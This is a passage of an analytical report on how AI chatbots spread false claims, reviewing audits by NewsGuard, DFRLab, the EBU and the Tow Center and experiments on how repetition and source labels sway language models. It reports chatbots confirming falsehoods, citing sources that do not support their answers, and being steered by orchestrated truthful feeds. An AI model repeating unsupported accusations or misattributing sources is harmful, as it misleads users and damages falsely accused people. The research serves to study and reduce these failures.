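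NewsGuard's headline, that the rate of false answers had nearly doubled, is accurate but omits that rebuttals also rose, by 14 points. Among the questions that chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from about 26% to 35%, which is much less than double. The 2025 chatbots are arguably better for someone who wants information, but they are not better for someone who has been falsely accused, because a repeated accusation harms her and a refusal to answer does not.

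The Decoder gives error rates of 10% for Claude, 17% for Gemini, 40% for ChatGPT and Meta AI, 47% for Perplexity and 57% for Inflection's Pi. Perplexity had rebutted every claim the year before. Each rate is based on only 30 answers, so one answer changes it by more than three points. ChatGPT's 12 errors in 30 are compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 58%, and the real uncertainty is wider because answers to three versions of the same claim aren't independent. Claude's error rate is probably lower than ChatGPT's, but the difference between Meta AI and Perplexity may be due to chance.

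Audit results also depend on the month's news. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) found that chatbots repeated a falsehood or declined to answer 40% of the time in June 2025. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) found a rate of 25% for July. The chatbots are unlikely to have improved that much in a month. A war and the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers were in the news in June, and Talbot and Olson write that reliable reports were often scarce or late. Results also vary by language. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese.

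NewsGuard has since moved to quarterly audits. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that eleven chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. That is lower than in August, but a different set of claims could explain the drop. NewsGuard tested the same eleven again in May 2026 and supplies the full results to readers who fill in a form.

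A more favourable result came in July 2026, when NewsGuard worked with the American broadcaster NPR. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Each chatbot got a neutral and a leading question about each story, but no malicious version. To count as a rebuttal, an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it or its sources correctly and reach the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots rebutted the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They were also less likely than ordinary search engines to give readers only the false story. NPR counted a search engine as failing only when every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story.

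### Before and after a correction

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which studies online deception, examined answers that Grok had given to real users. Its report, *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), covers 12 to 15 June 2025, when Grok 3 was the current model. Grok published about 450,000 posts in those four days. The language model GPT-4.1 classed nearly 130,000 of them as related to the conflict, and almost half of those dealt with misinformation or verification.

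An AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, drew 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok about it 353 times and got 312 answers. Before a Community Note appeared on the video, 31% of the answers said it showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Others placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and Grok sometimes contradicted itself within the same minute.

If a chatbot had a 31% chance of confirming a false claim each time it was asked, an audit that asked once would have roughly a two-in-three chance of recording a success. The risk to the person the claim is about depends on how many people ask, because a single confirmation is enough for a screenshot. If ten people asked and the answers were independent, the chance of at least one confirmation would be about 98%.

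Grok began citing the note within a minute of its earliest known appearance and used it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake. Grok's accuracy improved, though it still called the video real in some answers.

Grok could also answer consistently without a correction. When a post claimed that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, Grok said in more than 170 answers that it could not verify the claim. The same kind of answer would have protected Tellwright. Perhaps the claim about the general was easier to doubt because it was a bare assertion, while the video looked like proof.

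Grok did badly at identifying accounts. It told one user that a popular account with a paid blue check mark was "the official account of Iran's military" and told another user that it was not.

Early in the next war, in 2026, Grok drew heavily on one professional fact-checker. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counts Grok's mentions of Factnameh, ASL19's own Persian-language fact-checking service. They rose from three on 27 February to 147 on 28 February, when the war began, and 214 the day after. By the ceasefire on 8 April there were 560, in 17 languages. The count doesn't measure whether Grok's answers were correct, and ASL19 acknowledges that Grok sometimes failed to spot manipulated material. But the count is consistent with DFRLab's finding that Grok uses a correction when it can find one.

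Chatbots can have difficulty finding fact-checks. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked the software that AI companies use to collect web pages, and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did.

Chatbots sometimes repeat a false claim even after a correction is published. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots neutral questions about false claims before and after it published its fact-checks, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. The error rate can't be calculated without the number of questions asked. Six entries on its list came after the fact-checks were published. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro continued to describe a generated picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real.

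Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and investigations in the first 40 days of the war, but nobody would have published one about Tellwright on the evening of the crash.

### Whether chatbots can find the original

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in Columbia Journalism Review, describes a February 2025 test of a task close to tracing a rumour. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and copied a passage from each article. They gave the passages to eight search chatbots and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose passages for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among the first three results.

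The chatbots got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and a test version of Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was completely right on 28% and completely wrong on 57%. It answered all 200 of its queries and signalled doubt only 15 times. Microsoft's Copilot declined more queries than it answered, which kept its number of wrong answers down. But about 70% of the answers it gave were completely wrong, based on TechSpot's breakdown.

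Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages. Other chatbots linked to copies of articles. Perplexity Pro, for example, cited republished versions of three of the ten Texas Tribune articles, although Perplexity had a partnership with the publisher. Readers can usually trace a copied news article to its source because the copy names the original, but accusations copied on X are often posted without naming the original.

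*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (an association of public broadcasters) and the BBC, is one of the largest international studies of how chatbots handle news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put a common set of 30 questions to the free versions of four chatbots, in 14 languages. The study did not include Grok. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, added slant, and whether they separated fact from opinion. In the BBC's part of the study, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash.

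| Chatbot | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

All four chatbots had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers, so Gemini's poor overall result comes mostly from sourcing. In 54% of its answers, Gemini attributed information to a source, typically with a phrase such as "according to Radio France", and the journalists found the attribution wrong or couldn't verify it. No other chatbot did this in more than 4% of its answers.

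The test may have encouraged the habit, as the EBU recognises. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and Gemini may have responded by mentioning the broadcaster without using its material. If an ordinary user adds "check what the police say", the answer could perhaps begin "According to the police" without being based on any police statement.

The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between the two tests, the share of answers to the BBC's questions that had a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. NewsGuard's false-claim rate rose over roughly the same period. The two results don't conflict, because most of the broadcasters' questions were ordinary ones from audiences and had good sources available, while NewsGuard chose topics where falsehoods were already circulating.

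The broadcasters want to repeat the study regularly, but the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). NPR describes a newer paper from Washington University in St. Louis on the AI summaries above Google's search results. The cited sources did not support about one in nine of the summaries' factual claims.

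### What a link does and doesn't prove

A chatbot can cite a real page that doesn't support its answer, so checking a citation requires reading the page. Perplexity's answer to the German broadcaster ARD included the claim that ARD's news programme had described Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian, but the cited page contained no such description. The Finnish broadcaster Yle calls such references "ceremonial citations" because they give an impression of research without supporting the claims.

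A cited page can also be accurate and relevant without proving the claim in question. When users asked about another generated video, which showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok cited CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Their reports on the war were genuine, but they didn't prove that the video was real. Similarly, the article with Christi Hill's award photograph was genuine but wasn't evidence about an arrest.

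Even a cited page that contains the claim may have taken it from another source. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini attributed part of its answer to a Wikipedia page. That page credited "some media outlets" and referred to a paywalled Le Monde article, so a reader checking the sources would have given up without learning who first said it.

Several links cited by a chatbot can lead back to one post. In June 2025, X users falsely claimed that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran, and they shared a screenshot from a flight-tracking site with a plane icon above the country. The tracking site and the airline, Cargolux, both said that no Cargolux plane had entered Iranian airspace. Britain's Telegraph and Australia's News.com.au had already carried the story when NewsGuard asked eleven chatbots about it six days after the first post.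 Six of the chatbots repeated it as fact. Perplexity's account on X wrote that "multiple credible reports" confirmed the landing.

The claim appeared in two news outlets in different countries and in a great many posts, but all of them depended on a misreading of the same flight data, so together they were about as strong as evidence as the first post alone. Checking each outlet's reputation would not have helped, since NewsGuard itself gives News.com.au its top score of 100, but asking how each outlet knew would have. Talbot and Olson point out that a chatbot can't telephone the airline.

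A later search could then return Perplexity's reply, or a similar one from Grok, as evidence for the same claim, a problem known as circular sourcing. This happened in July 2025 when Grok searched for its own surname, and the machine-written sites that NewsGuard describes could cause it across the wider web. None of these audits measured how often it happens, but Grok published more than 100,000 posts a day in June 2025, which gave later searches many to find.

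### What a full provenance record would contain

Most of Grok's public answers in early 2026 named no specific source. Even a link to the exact post about Tellwright would give readers only a small part of what they need to judge the accusation. A full record would contain roughly the following.

| Entry | In Tellwright's case |
|---|---|
| The claim | The exact words, and how they changed from a guess to "the police have confirmed it" |
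| Earliest known post | The post from 6.20, with its author's account and a saved copy |
| The author's grounds | Her car is the same colour; the author didn't see the crash |
| Copies | 39 later posts, each marked as a repetition |
| Additions | The staff photograph and the supposed police confirmation, each traced separately |
| The accounts | Their age and history, and whether anyone has confirmed who runs them |
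| Identity | Whatever ties the name, the face and the crash to one person, which here is nothing |
| Independent evidence | Police statements, witnesses, and her employer's confirmation that she was at work |
| Chatbot answers | Grok's reply, marked as derived from the posts so that nobody counts it again |
| The search | The queries, the time, the posts returned and the model version |
| Later events | Deleted posts, corrections and the arrest of somebody else |

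The second row is worded "earliest known" because the first person to name her may have done so in a closed group or in a post that has since disappeared. Software could supply most of the rest, but learning the author's grounds would often mean asking the author, and independent evidence may take days to arrive. An incomplete record would still be useful, because the gaps are a reason not to name anyone.

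Publishing the full record would spread the accusation. A company could keep the record private and release it to the accused person or a court. The reader in the thread needs only one sentence, such as "The police have not named the driver, and the name people are repeating comes from one post that gave no evidence."

The Tow Center tested whether chatbots could find an original article, and the broadcasters checked whether a cited page supported the answer. Neither checked whether several sources shared one origin, which is what a reader would most need to know about forty posts repeating an accusation.

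### Objections to the audits

Google said NPR's questions were "rare" and did not represent normal use. That is a fair objection to reading the results as an overall error rate, but a much weaker defence of the failures, because false accusations against private people do serious harm even though they are also rare. NewsGuard's malicious prompts are easier to criticise, since most people who ask about a suspect aren't trying to defeat a safeguard. Leading questions are harder to criticise on those grounds, because someone who has just read a rumour and believes it would naturally ask, "Why did she drive off?"

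Google also said that many of the answers marked as failures had given useful context and links. Meta AI, asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, credited the story to a magazine that had never published it, and only in the sixth paragraph of its answer added that it had found no official confirmation. NPR did not count such answers as rebuttals. That seems right, given that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click on links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). Public replies on X are also seldom long enough to include a caveat that late.

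The auditors have interests that could affect which questions they ask and which numbers they put first. NewsGuard sells data that AI companies can use to correct the faults it reports. The EBU's members compete with chatbots for audiences and are pressing regulators to enforce existing law. Their journalists judged how chatbots treated their own employers' work. Even so, NewsGuard took part in the test that found chatbots safer than search engines, and the EBU reported the BBC's improved results. The Tow Center's work is the easiest for outsiders to check because it offers its data for download.

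Results also go out of date quickly. The Tow Center tested Grok 2 and an early Grok 3, and DFRLab studied Grok 3, but newer models have long since replaced them. Auditors can repeat their tests, but the companies also see the results. After NPR shared its failed questions with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing summaries for them, and Google said that some of its answers had already changed. Repeating the same questions would overstate the improvement, while using new ones would make the two rounds harder to compare.

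### Accusations against private people

None of these audits tested accusations against private individuals. NewsGuard came closest in August 2025, when it asked chatbots whether the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep", a false claim from a Russian influence operation. But a prominent politician can answer such a claim in public. In the broadcasters' study, Perplexity named five supposed children of Vladimir Putin without giving a source. ChatGPT also made a mistake about a British man whose murder conviction a court had quashed, but it was about when the police had reopened their investigation, not about his innocence.

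The gap has practical reasons. Auditors need claims with an established answer, so they choose claims that fact-checkers have already investigated. They would also have to type a real person's name next to a false accusation, perhaps hundreds of times, and publish the results. They could use people who have already spoken out, such as Hill, but a search for her name now returns her denials. A test would therefore not reproduce the first hours, when she needed protection and the search returned mostly accusations. Researchers can avoid the problem by inventing people and sources, but only in a controlled experiment.

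The published scores may be too optimistic for people like Tellwright. Wack, who also studied requests to Grok on X, told NPR about a working paper that found chatbots gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce. The claims NewsGuard tested had already been fact-checked by the time of the test, but the only reliable sources on Tellwright were a staff page and the results of a charity run.

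## Experiments on how models weigh conflicting sources

An auditor who asks a public chatbot about a rumour can't control what its search returns, so a wrong answer may come from poor search results, poor judgement of good ones, or both. In a laboratory experiment, researchers write the sources themselves and change one thing at a time. They often invent the people and facts too, so that the model can't answer from its training data.

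### A score for the influence of a source

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models came from four families (Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3) and had between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

The researchers started with 373 invented people, places, organisations and other entities, and created 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts by changing one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters. With no sources named, the models chose the altered fact about half the time, so neither version was noticeably more plausible.

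They then attributed the facts to four types of invented source: government agencies, newspapers, people with ordinary names, and social media users with handles such as @GrantedMortal7505. Using invented newspapers shows how a model treats newspapers in general, whereas its response to a real one might depend on what it learned about that newspaper from its training text.

In one example, two tables describe a woman called Sarah Kim and differ only in her date of birth. The "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" gives October 1986 and the other table gives August 1987. The model has to answer A or B. Schuster and colleagues didn't use its written answer but read off the probability it assigned to each letter, and calculated a source preference score:

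score = P(answer when the sources are named) − P(same answer when no sources are named)

As an invented example, suppose a model gives the October date a probability of 52% when neither table has a source. The probability rises to 67% when the October table is attributed to the registry and the August table to a social media user. The score is 67 − 52 = +15 points in favour of the registry. If repeating the user's table lowers the probability of the October date to 37%, the score becomes 37 − 52 = −15, a shift of 30 points, and the model now favours the user over the registry.

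Subtracting the first probability removes any bias the model already had toward one date. Many models also favour whichever table comes first, or whichever comes second, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

### Which sources the models favoured

All 13 models gave more weight to a fact with a source of any type than to one marked "No source available". When both facts had sources, government ranked first overall and newspapers second, with individuals and social media users together at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. The overall ranking stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions or changed the answer labels.

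All the models also tended to favour social media users assigned 1,000 to 999,999 followers over those assigned 1 to 99, and newspapers with higher circulation over those with lower. The preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article number, so the models were not simply favouring larger numbers.

A preference for popular accounts would be unhelpful in the Tellwright case. The account that first named her had a few dozen followers. These models would give more weight to any popular account that copied it, although the copying account's owner knew even less about the crash.

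*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found less consistent results for follower counts. The researchers gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same meaning, labelled them with different outlets, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards. They also replaced the outlets' names with credentials such as follower counts on X. Some models favoured outlets with more followers, and others favoured those with fewer. The two studies addressed different questions, and Khan and colleagues used the follower counts of established news outlets, which may all have looked large. A gap between 50 and 500,000 followers is probably easier for a model to use.

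Khan and colleagues also compared different ways of identifying the same outlet. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it was given the outlet's name, but in only 53% when it was given the outlet's X handle. Models transferred their preferences to handles that closely resembled a familiar name, which the researchers think could make impersonation possible. On a live feed, models could therefore give less weight to a genuine correction from an obscure handle and more to a fake account whose handle resembles a police force's. The researchers did not test fake accounts directly, and neither study tested paid badges.

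A chatbot's statement that it puts official sources first is weak evidence that it does, because models' stated preferences between sources often differ from their behaviour. Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible and compared the answers with the models' behaviour on conflicting facts. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference pointed the same way as the behaviour but was stronger, and in 38 it pointed the opposite way.

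### The effect of a second copy

The main experiment on repetition presented conflicting facts from a government agency and social media users, the highest- and lowest-ranked sources. The researchers varied how many users supported the social media version and how many times the table containing it appeared. The figures are the average shift in the score towards that version, compared with one user and one table.

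| | Table appears once | Table appears twice |
|---|---|---|
| One user | starting point | 30.0 points |
| Two users | 6.2 points | 33.9 points |

Naming a second user in the heading of a single table moved the score by about 6 points, and all the models still favoured the government. Printing the same user's table twice moved it by 30 points, and all the models switched to favouring the social media source. When the table already appeared twice, attributing the second copy to a different user added only about 4 points.

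A careful reader would do the reverse, because only the second person might know something new. The models' repetition bias was therefore mostly a response to repeated text, and the number of people making the claim had little effect. However, a second name in a heading is easy to overlook, so the test may understate how much the models would respond to two clearly separate witnesses.

*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested four small open models on 160 words from a single source supporting one side of a question. It presented the text either as one record or as four records of 40 words each. Splitting the text raised the probability of that side's answer by 10 to 33 percentage points, without repeating or changing any words. When the words came from four sources, merging them into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points.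 If this carries over to X, an accuser who writes four short posts will have more influence than one who puts the same text into a single long post.

### Copies without a contradicting source

In the experiments on conflicting facts, the model always had a second version to choose. A search for Tellwright's name on the evening of the crash would have found only the accusation. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) comes closer to that situation. The researchers showed four models news reports that made false but ordinary claims about invented people, such as where someone was born, and asked whether each claim was true. No report contradicted the claim. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

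| Evidence shown | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three identical reports, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten identical reports, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
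| Three identical reports with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

For the two smaller models, three copies from different outlets had much the same effect as three confirmations. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so copies had almost no further effect. A model like that would probably name Tellwright after reading the post from 6.20 alone, so discounting the other thirty-nine posts would not help her.

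Exact copies had much less effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, than on the two smaller ones. Its acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, which could be due to chance. But it accepted every false claim when three reports worded the claim differently, as many people do when they pass on a rumour. All four models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so nothing in the reports helped them tell the two apart.

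The smaller models also accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. Part of the drop came from phi4 running out of space before it reached a verdict, but acceptance still fell when the researchers left those answers out. We therefore can't assume that the rise from one copy to three would continue up to the forty posts about Tellwright.

Other evidence also suggests that models detect exact copies. Kawada and Kellis (2026) found in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* that most of the models they tested strongly discounted exact repetitions. They also found that attributing a message to a source changed its weight, even when nothing confirmed the attribution. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Ross and colleagues in which duplicates and paraphrases did little to improve a model's answers, while varied documents helped a lot. That experiment measured the accuracy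 of the answers, though, and a copy can make a model more confident without making it more accurate.

These results are fairly consistent with each other if capable models have learned to discount word-for-word copies but not rewordings. In that case, forty plain reposts of an accusation would be less dangerous than ten posts by people who each put it in their own words.

### When the model knows which reports are copies

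A model may over-count copies because it hasn't identified them as copies, or because it can't work out how much weight to give them. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) isolated the second problem, using more recent models than the other experiments.

Each puzzle has a hidden value of either 0 or 1. Two sources each issue three reports about it, and each report is right 65% of the time. The prompt states which reports share a source and how closely their errors are linked, so a program can calculate the exact probability that the value is 1.

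Suppose one source reports 1 three times, and 0 and 1 were equally likely beforehand. If the later two reports merely repeat the first, the three count as one report, and the probability of 1 is 65%. If they are independent, each multiplies the odds of 1 by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, and the probability is about 87%. Half of the puzzles fell between these two cases. At one intermediate setting, three agreeing reports counted as 1.27 independent ones.

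Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol answered within a tenth of a percentage point of the exact probability in nearly every puzzle. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, over-counted agreeing reports at every setting. When the later reports were pure repeats, its error was about as large as if it had treated every report as independent. GPT-6 Luna's answers stayed too close to the starting probability.

So the best models of late 2026 can weigh copies correctly when they have exact information about how the copies came about. A live feed seldom includes that information, and the puzzles don't test whether models can find it.

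Less precise information can also cause errors. In the Metales experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, true or false, when a note attributed three identical reports to one wire story. It had accepted 64% of false claims from a single report with no note, so it wasn't counting the three copies as one report. It seems to have treated the note as a warning. For someone facing a false accusation, this mistake is safer than accepting the claim.

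### Reducing repetition bias

Schuster and colleagues first tried prompting the model to identify the sources behind each answer, assess their credibility, and not be influenced by "simple repetition of information". This moved the scores back towards the government, and it helped more when one user's table appeared twice than when two users agreed. In most cases it wasn't enough to restore the original ranking. Khan and colleagues similarly had little success prompting models to disregard their source preferences.

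Schuster and colleagues then retrained one of their smallest models, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. They kept a frozen copy of the original as a "teacher" and trained a "student" to imitate it. The teacher saw each pair of conflicting tables once. The student saw the same pair, sometimes with one table repeated, and training pushed it to give the answer the teacher had given without the repetition. The quantity that training reduced was

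0.2 × (difference from the teacher without repetition) + 0.8 × (difference from the teacher with repetition)

where "difference" is a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The second term teaches the student to ignore the repeated table. The first stops it from losing its source preferences in the process. A final round of training used only the first term.

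The student trained on 1,500 pairs about 12 of the entities, attributed to newspapers and individuals. The test used the other 361 entities and two source types the student had not seen in training, government agencies and social media users. The researchers also added a prompt about credibility, so the results, averaged over seven training runs, combine the effects of the training and the prompt.

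| Comparison | Shift from repetition, before and after | Preference for government without repetition, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.6 points | 29.6 → 21.5 points |
| Government against a social media user | 33.2 → 7.2 points | 3.4 → 9.1 points |

The headline figures come from the first row, where training cut repetition bias by 79.2% and kept 72.5% of the original preference. The second row is closer to what happens on a live feed. Before training, the model barely preferred a government agency to a social media user, and repeating the user's table once put the user about 30 points ahead (3.4 − 33.2). After training, the agency stayed ahead by about 2 points (9.1 − 7.2). That is a large improvement, but a third copy might erase the agency's lead, and the researchers didn't test one.

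This training also makes the model keep its existing preferences. If a model gives more weight to accounts with many followers, it will continue to do so. The training can't help when every retrieved post makes the same accusation, because there is no better source to favor. Schuster and colleagues note that deleting duplicate tables would have worked as well in their set-up. They add that real search results are harder to deduplicate, because deleting copies without regard to their sources could remove genuine agreement.

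### Repetition in a simulated feed

*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) examines whether models show the same illusory truth effect as people. It presents the repetition in a format that is more like a social media feed than a table is.

The researchers told each model to act as a social media user and showed it five short feeds of four posts. One post appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 appeared once each. For each post, the model could comment, reshare or do nothing. It then rated the repeated statement and three it had not seen on a scale from 1 to 7. In separate runs, it rated them for truth, importance, interest or sentiment. They used 100 statements with ten different sets of surrounding posts and collected 336,000 ratings from four small models.

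| Model | Change in truth rating for the repeated statement | Change in importance rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | +0.98 | +0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | +1.01 | +1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

Only in Gemma did repetition raise truth ratings more than any other rating, the pattern the researchers looked for. Repetition raised Qwen's ratings on every scale, most of all importance, so its higher truth ratings may reflect a general response to familiar text. The distinction hardly matters for an accused person, because the accusation gains about a point of credibility either way.

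The differences between models are more important. Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 were also in the Schuster study, where repetition swayed every model, but Llama's truth ratings hardly moved in the simulated feed. Schuster's models had to choose between two versions of a fact, with the repeated version in front of them when they answered, whereas Bouleimen's models rated each of four statements separately after reading the feeds. Repetition bias therefore seems to depend on the question as well as the model, and a result from one set-up may not hold in another.

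Differences between the sets of surrounding posts accounted for 25% of the variation in ratings, about as much as differences between the statements themselves. A chatbot could therefore give different answers about the same accusation depending on what else its search returned.

### True posts that suggest a false conclusion

All these experiments involve a source that states something false, but a feed can also mislead when every post in it is true. Suppose one post says that the car that hit the cyclist was blue, another that Nora Tellwright drives a blue car, and a third that she often takes that road home. Each post could pass a fact-check on its own, but a reader who sees all three could conclude that she was the driver.

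In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested how readily models draw such conclusions. They collected 1,090 false or unverified rumours from six events on Twitter, including the Sydney café siege and the Germanwings crash, both of which Zubiaga and colleagues had studied. GPT-4.1-mini played three roles to produce a feed for each rumour. A "writer" chose true details that made the rumour plausible, an "editor" divided them into posts and put them in a suggestive order, and a "director" checked them against the records and asked for revisions. No post could state the rumour as an established fact.

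A second model then read the feed and wrote down its own interpretation before seeing the rumour. Next, it read the rumour and judged whether the feed supported it. The researchers tested 14 models in this role, five times per rumour: five GPT models up to GPT-4.1, three versions of Claude Haiku up to 4.5, three Qwen2.5 models and three small DeepSeek models.

Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumour more than 65% of the time. The average was 74.4% for the commercial models and 70.3% for the open ones. In a feed about the Sydney siege, one post mentioned 13 people and others mentioned hostages, and the model concluded that there were 13 hostages, although no post had said so.

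Having several copies of a model vote, or adding a separate model as a reviewer, helped little. When five copies voted, the majority still accepted 60% to 75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A separate model that reviewed the feed and all five reports accepted 58% to 70%. The five copies had read the same posts and tended to fill the same gap in the same way, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. Telling two of the smaller models to reason step by step made them accept more rumours.

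Much of the effect came from arranging the posts carefully. For one event, the full procedure achieved 77.0% acceptance, compared with 26.8% for a single prompt that did everything at once. Ordinary users who pile onto a stranger don't plan their posts like this, so the higher figure describes a deliberate campaign. The lower figure may be closer to what unplanned posts that are true but suggestive would achieve, though the feeds behind it were also meant to mislead.

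The researchers also built a monitor that checks whether any single post directly establishes the conclusion and warns the model if none does. It raised the share of correct decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points across four models. That gain is hard to interpret because only the monitored models could answer "uncertain", which counted as correct for a rumour. The test contained 158 rumours and 80 true claims, so a model that never accepted a claim would have been right 66% of the time. With the monitor, the four models were right 68% to 77% of the time in the version of the test with fictional names, which is only slightly better. However, a tool that mostly makes a model more reluctant to accept claims could still be useful for accusations against private people.

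### From the laboratory to a live feed

We can't infer Grok's error rate from these results. Schuster, Metales, Shao, Bouleimen, Hu and their colleagues did not test Grok, and apart from the puzzles, most of the experiments used small or older models. The researchers also supplied the models' evidence, whereas a chatbot with live search chooses its own queries and can search again if the first results seem thin.

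Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the problem. A chatbot writing freely can say that nobody has confirmed a name, which a choice between A and B does not allow. Schuster and colleagues tested this by adding the option "Can't be answered". Declining was the right response when no sources were named, but nine of the 13 models gave that option an average probability of 20% or less. The highest was 59%, for a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters.

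In the Metales experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of false claims from a single report when it had to answer true or false, but only 11% when it could also answer "unsure". Three identical copies of the report raised that 11% to 59%, and three differently worded reports raised it to 100%. A live feed would show the model several versions of an unsupported report, and being able to answer "unsure" did not protect it against those.

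The scores are also hard to convert into a number of wrong answers. If a model always writes its more probable answer, a 30-point shift from 95% to 65% leaves the reply unchanged, while a shift from 65% to 35% reverses it. An average shift of 30 points could therefore change many answers or few.

In other respects the experiments were easier for models than a real feed. The tables carried clear labels such as "Civil Registry", and one of the two versions usually came from a respectable source, which is often missing in the first hours after an accusation. The repeated table appeared only twice, word for word, with no angry comments, photographs or leading question from the user. On X, a popular account can repeat a claim in new words without saying where it came from, which combines two features that swayed models in these tests.

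The experiments also leave accusations largely untested, because nearly all the invented facts were neutral details such as birthplaces and building materials. Developers may train chatbots to be more careful about crimes than about birthdays, in which case chatbots would be less likely to accept accusations than these claims. The closest example to an accusation that Hu and colleagues print is a rumour that the police in Ferguson, Missouri, were running a smear campaign, which concerns a police department rather than a private individual.

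Researchers could run a more direct test by creating a closed copy of a social platform, filling it with posts about invented people, and letting current chatbots search it and answer in their own words. They could start with one unsupported accusation, then add exact copies, rewordings, popular accounts and paid badges one at a time, and count how often each chatbot names the person as guilty. Some accusations would need to be true and properly supported, so that a chatbot could not get a perfect score by refusing to name anyone.

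## Tests of ways to stop models repeating accusations

A chatbot's developer can try to stop an accusation when the chatbot selects its sources, when it writes the answer, or after the answer is public. The developer can also retrain the model to be less swayed by repeated claims, as Schuster and colleagues did with a small model. Telling a model to discount repetition requires no retraining, but among the Llama models they tested, only the largest returned to its original ranking of sources. Researchers have tested several of the other remedies, mostly on political claims and invented facts. Most rules about naming people are still proposals.

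### Filtering, weighting and describing sources

*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of using information about a source. Its dataset, CONFACT, contains 611 fact-checked claims for which Google returned both supporting and contradicting pages, as judged by GPT-4. Three small models read the five most relevant passages and answered yes or no. Credibility ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website where volunteers assess news outlets.

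- Filtering removes every page from an outlet with a low rating.
- Weighting keeps all the pages but ranks each passage by its relevance plus 0.8 times its credibility.
- Adding background puts a description of the outlet's ownership, bias and record next to each passage and leaves the judgement to the model.

| Accuracy on 611 claims | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about sources | 71.4% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
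| Filtering | 71.5% | 78.4% | 77.7% |
| Weighting | 67.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Adding background | 73.2% | 79.2% | 79.9% |

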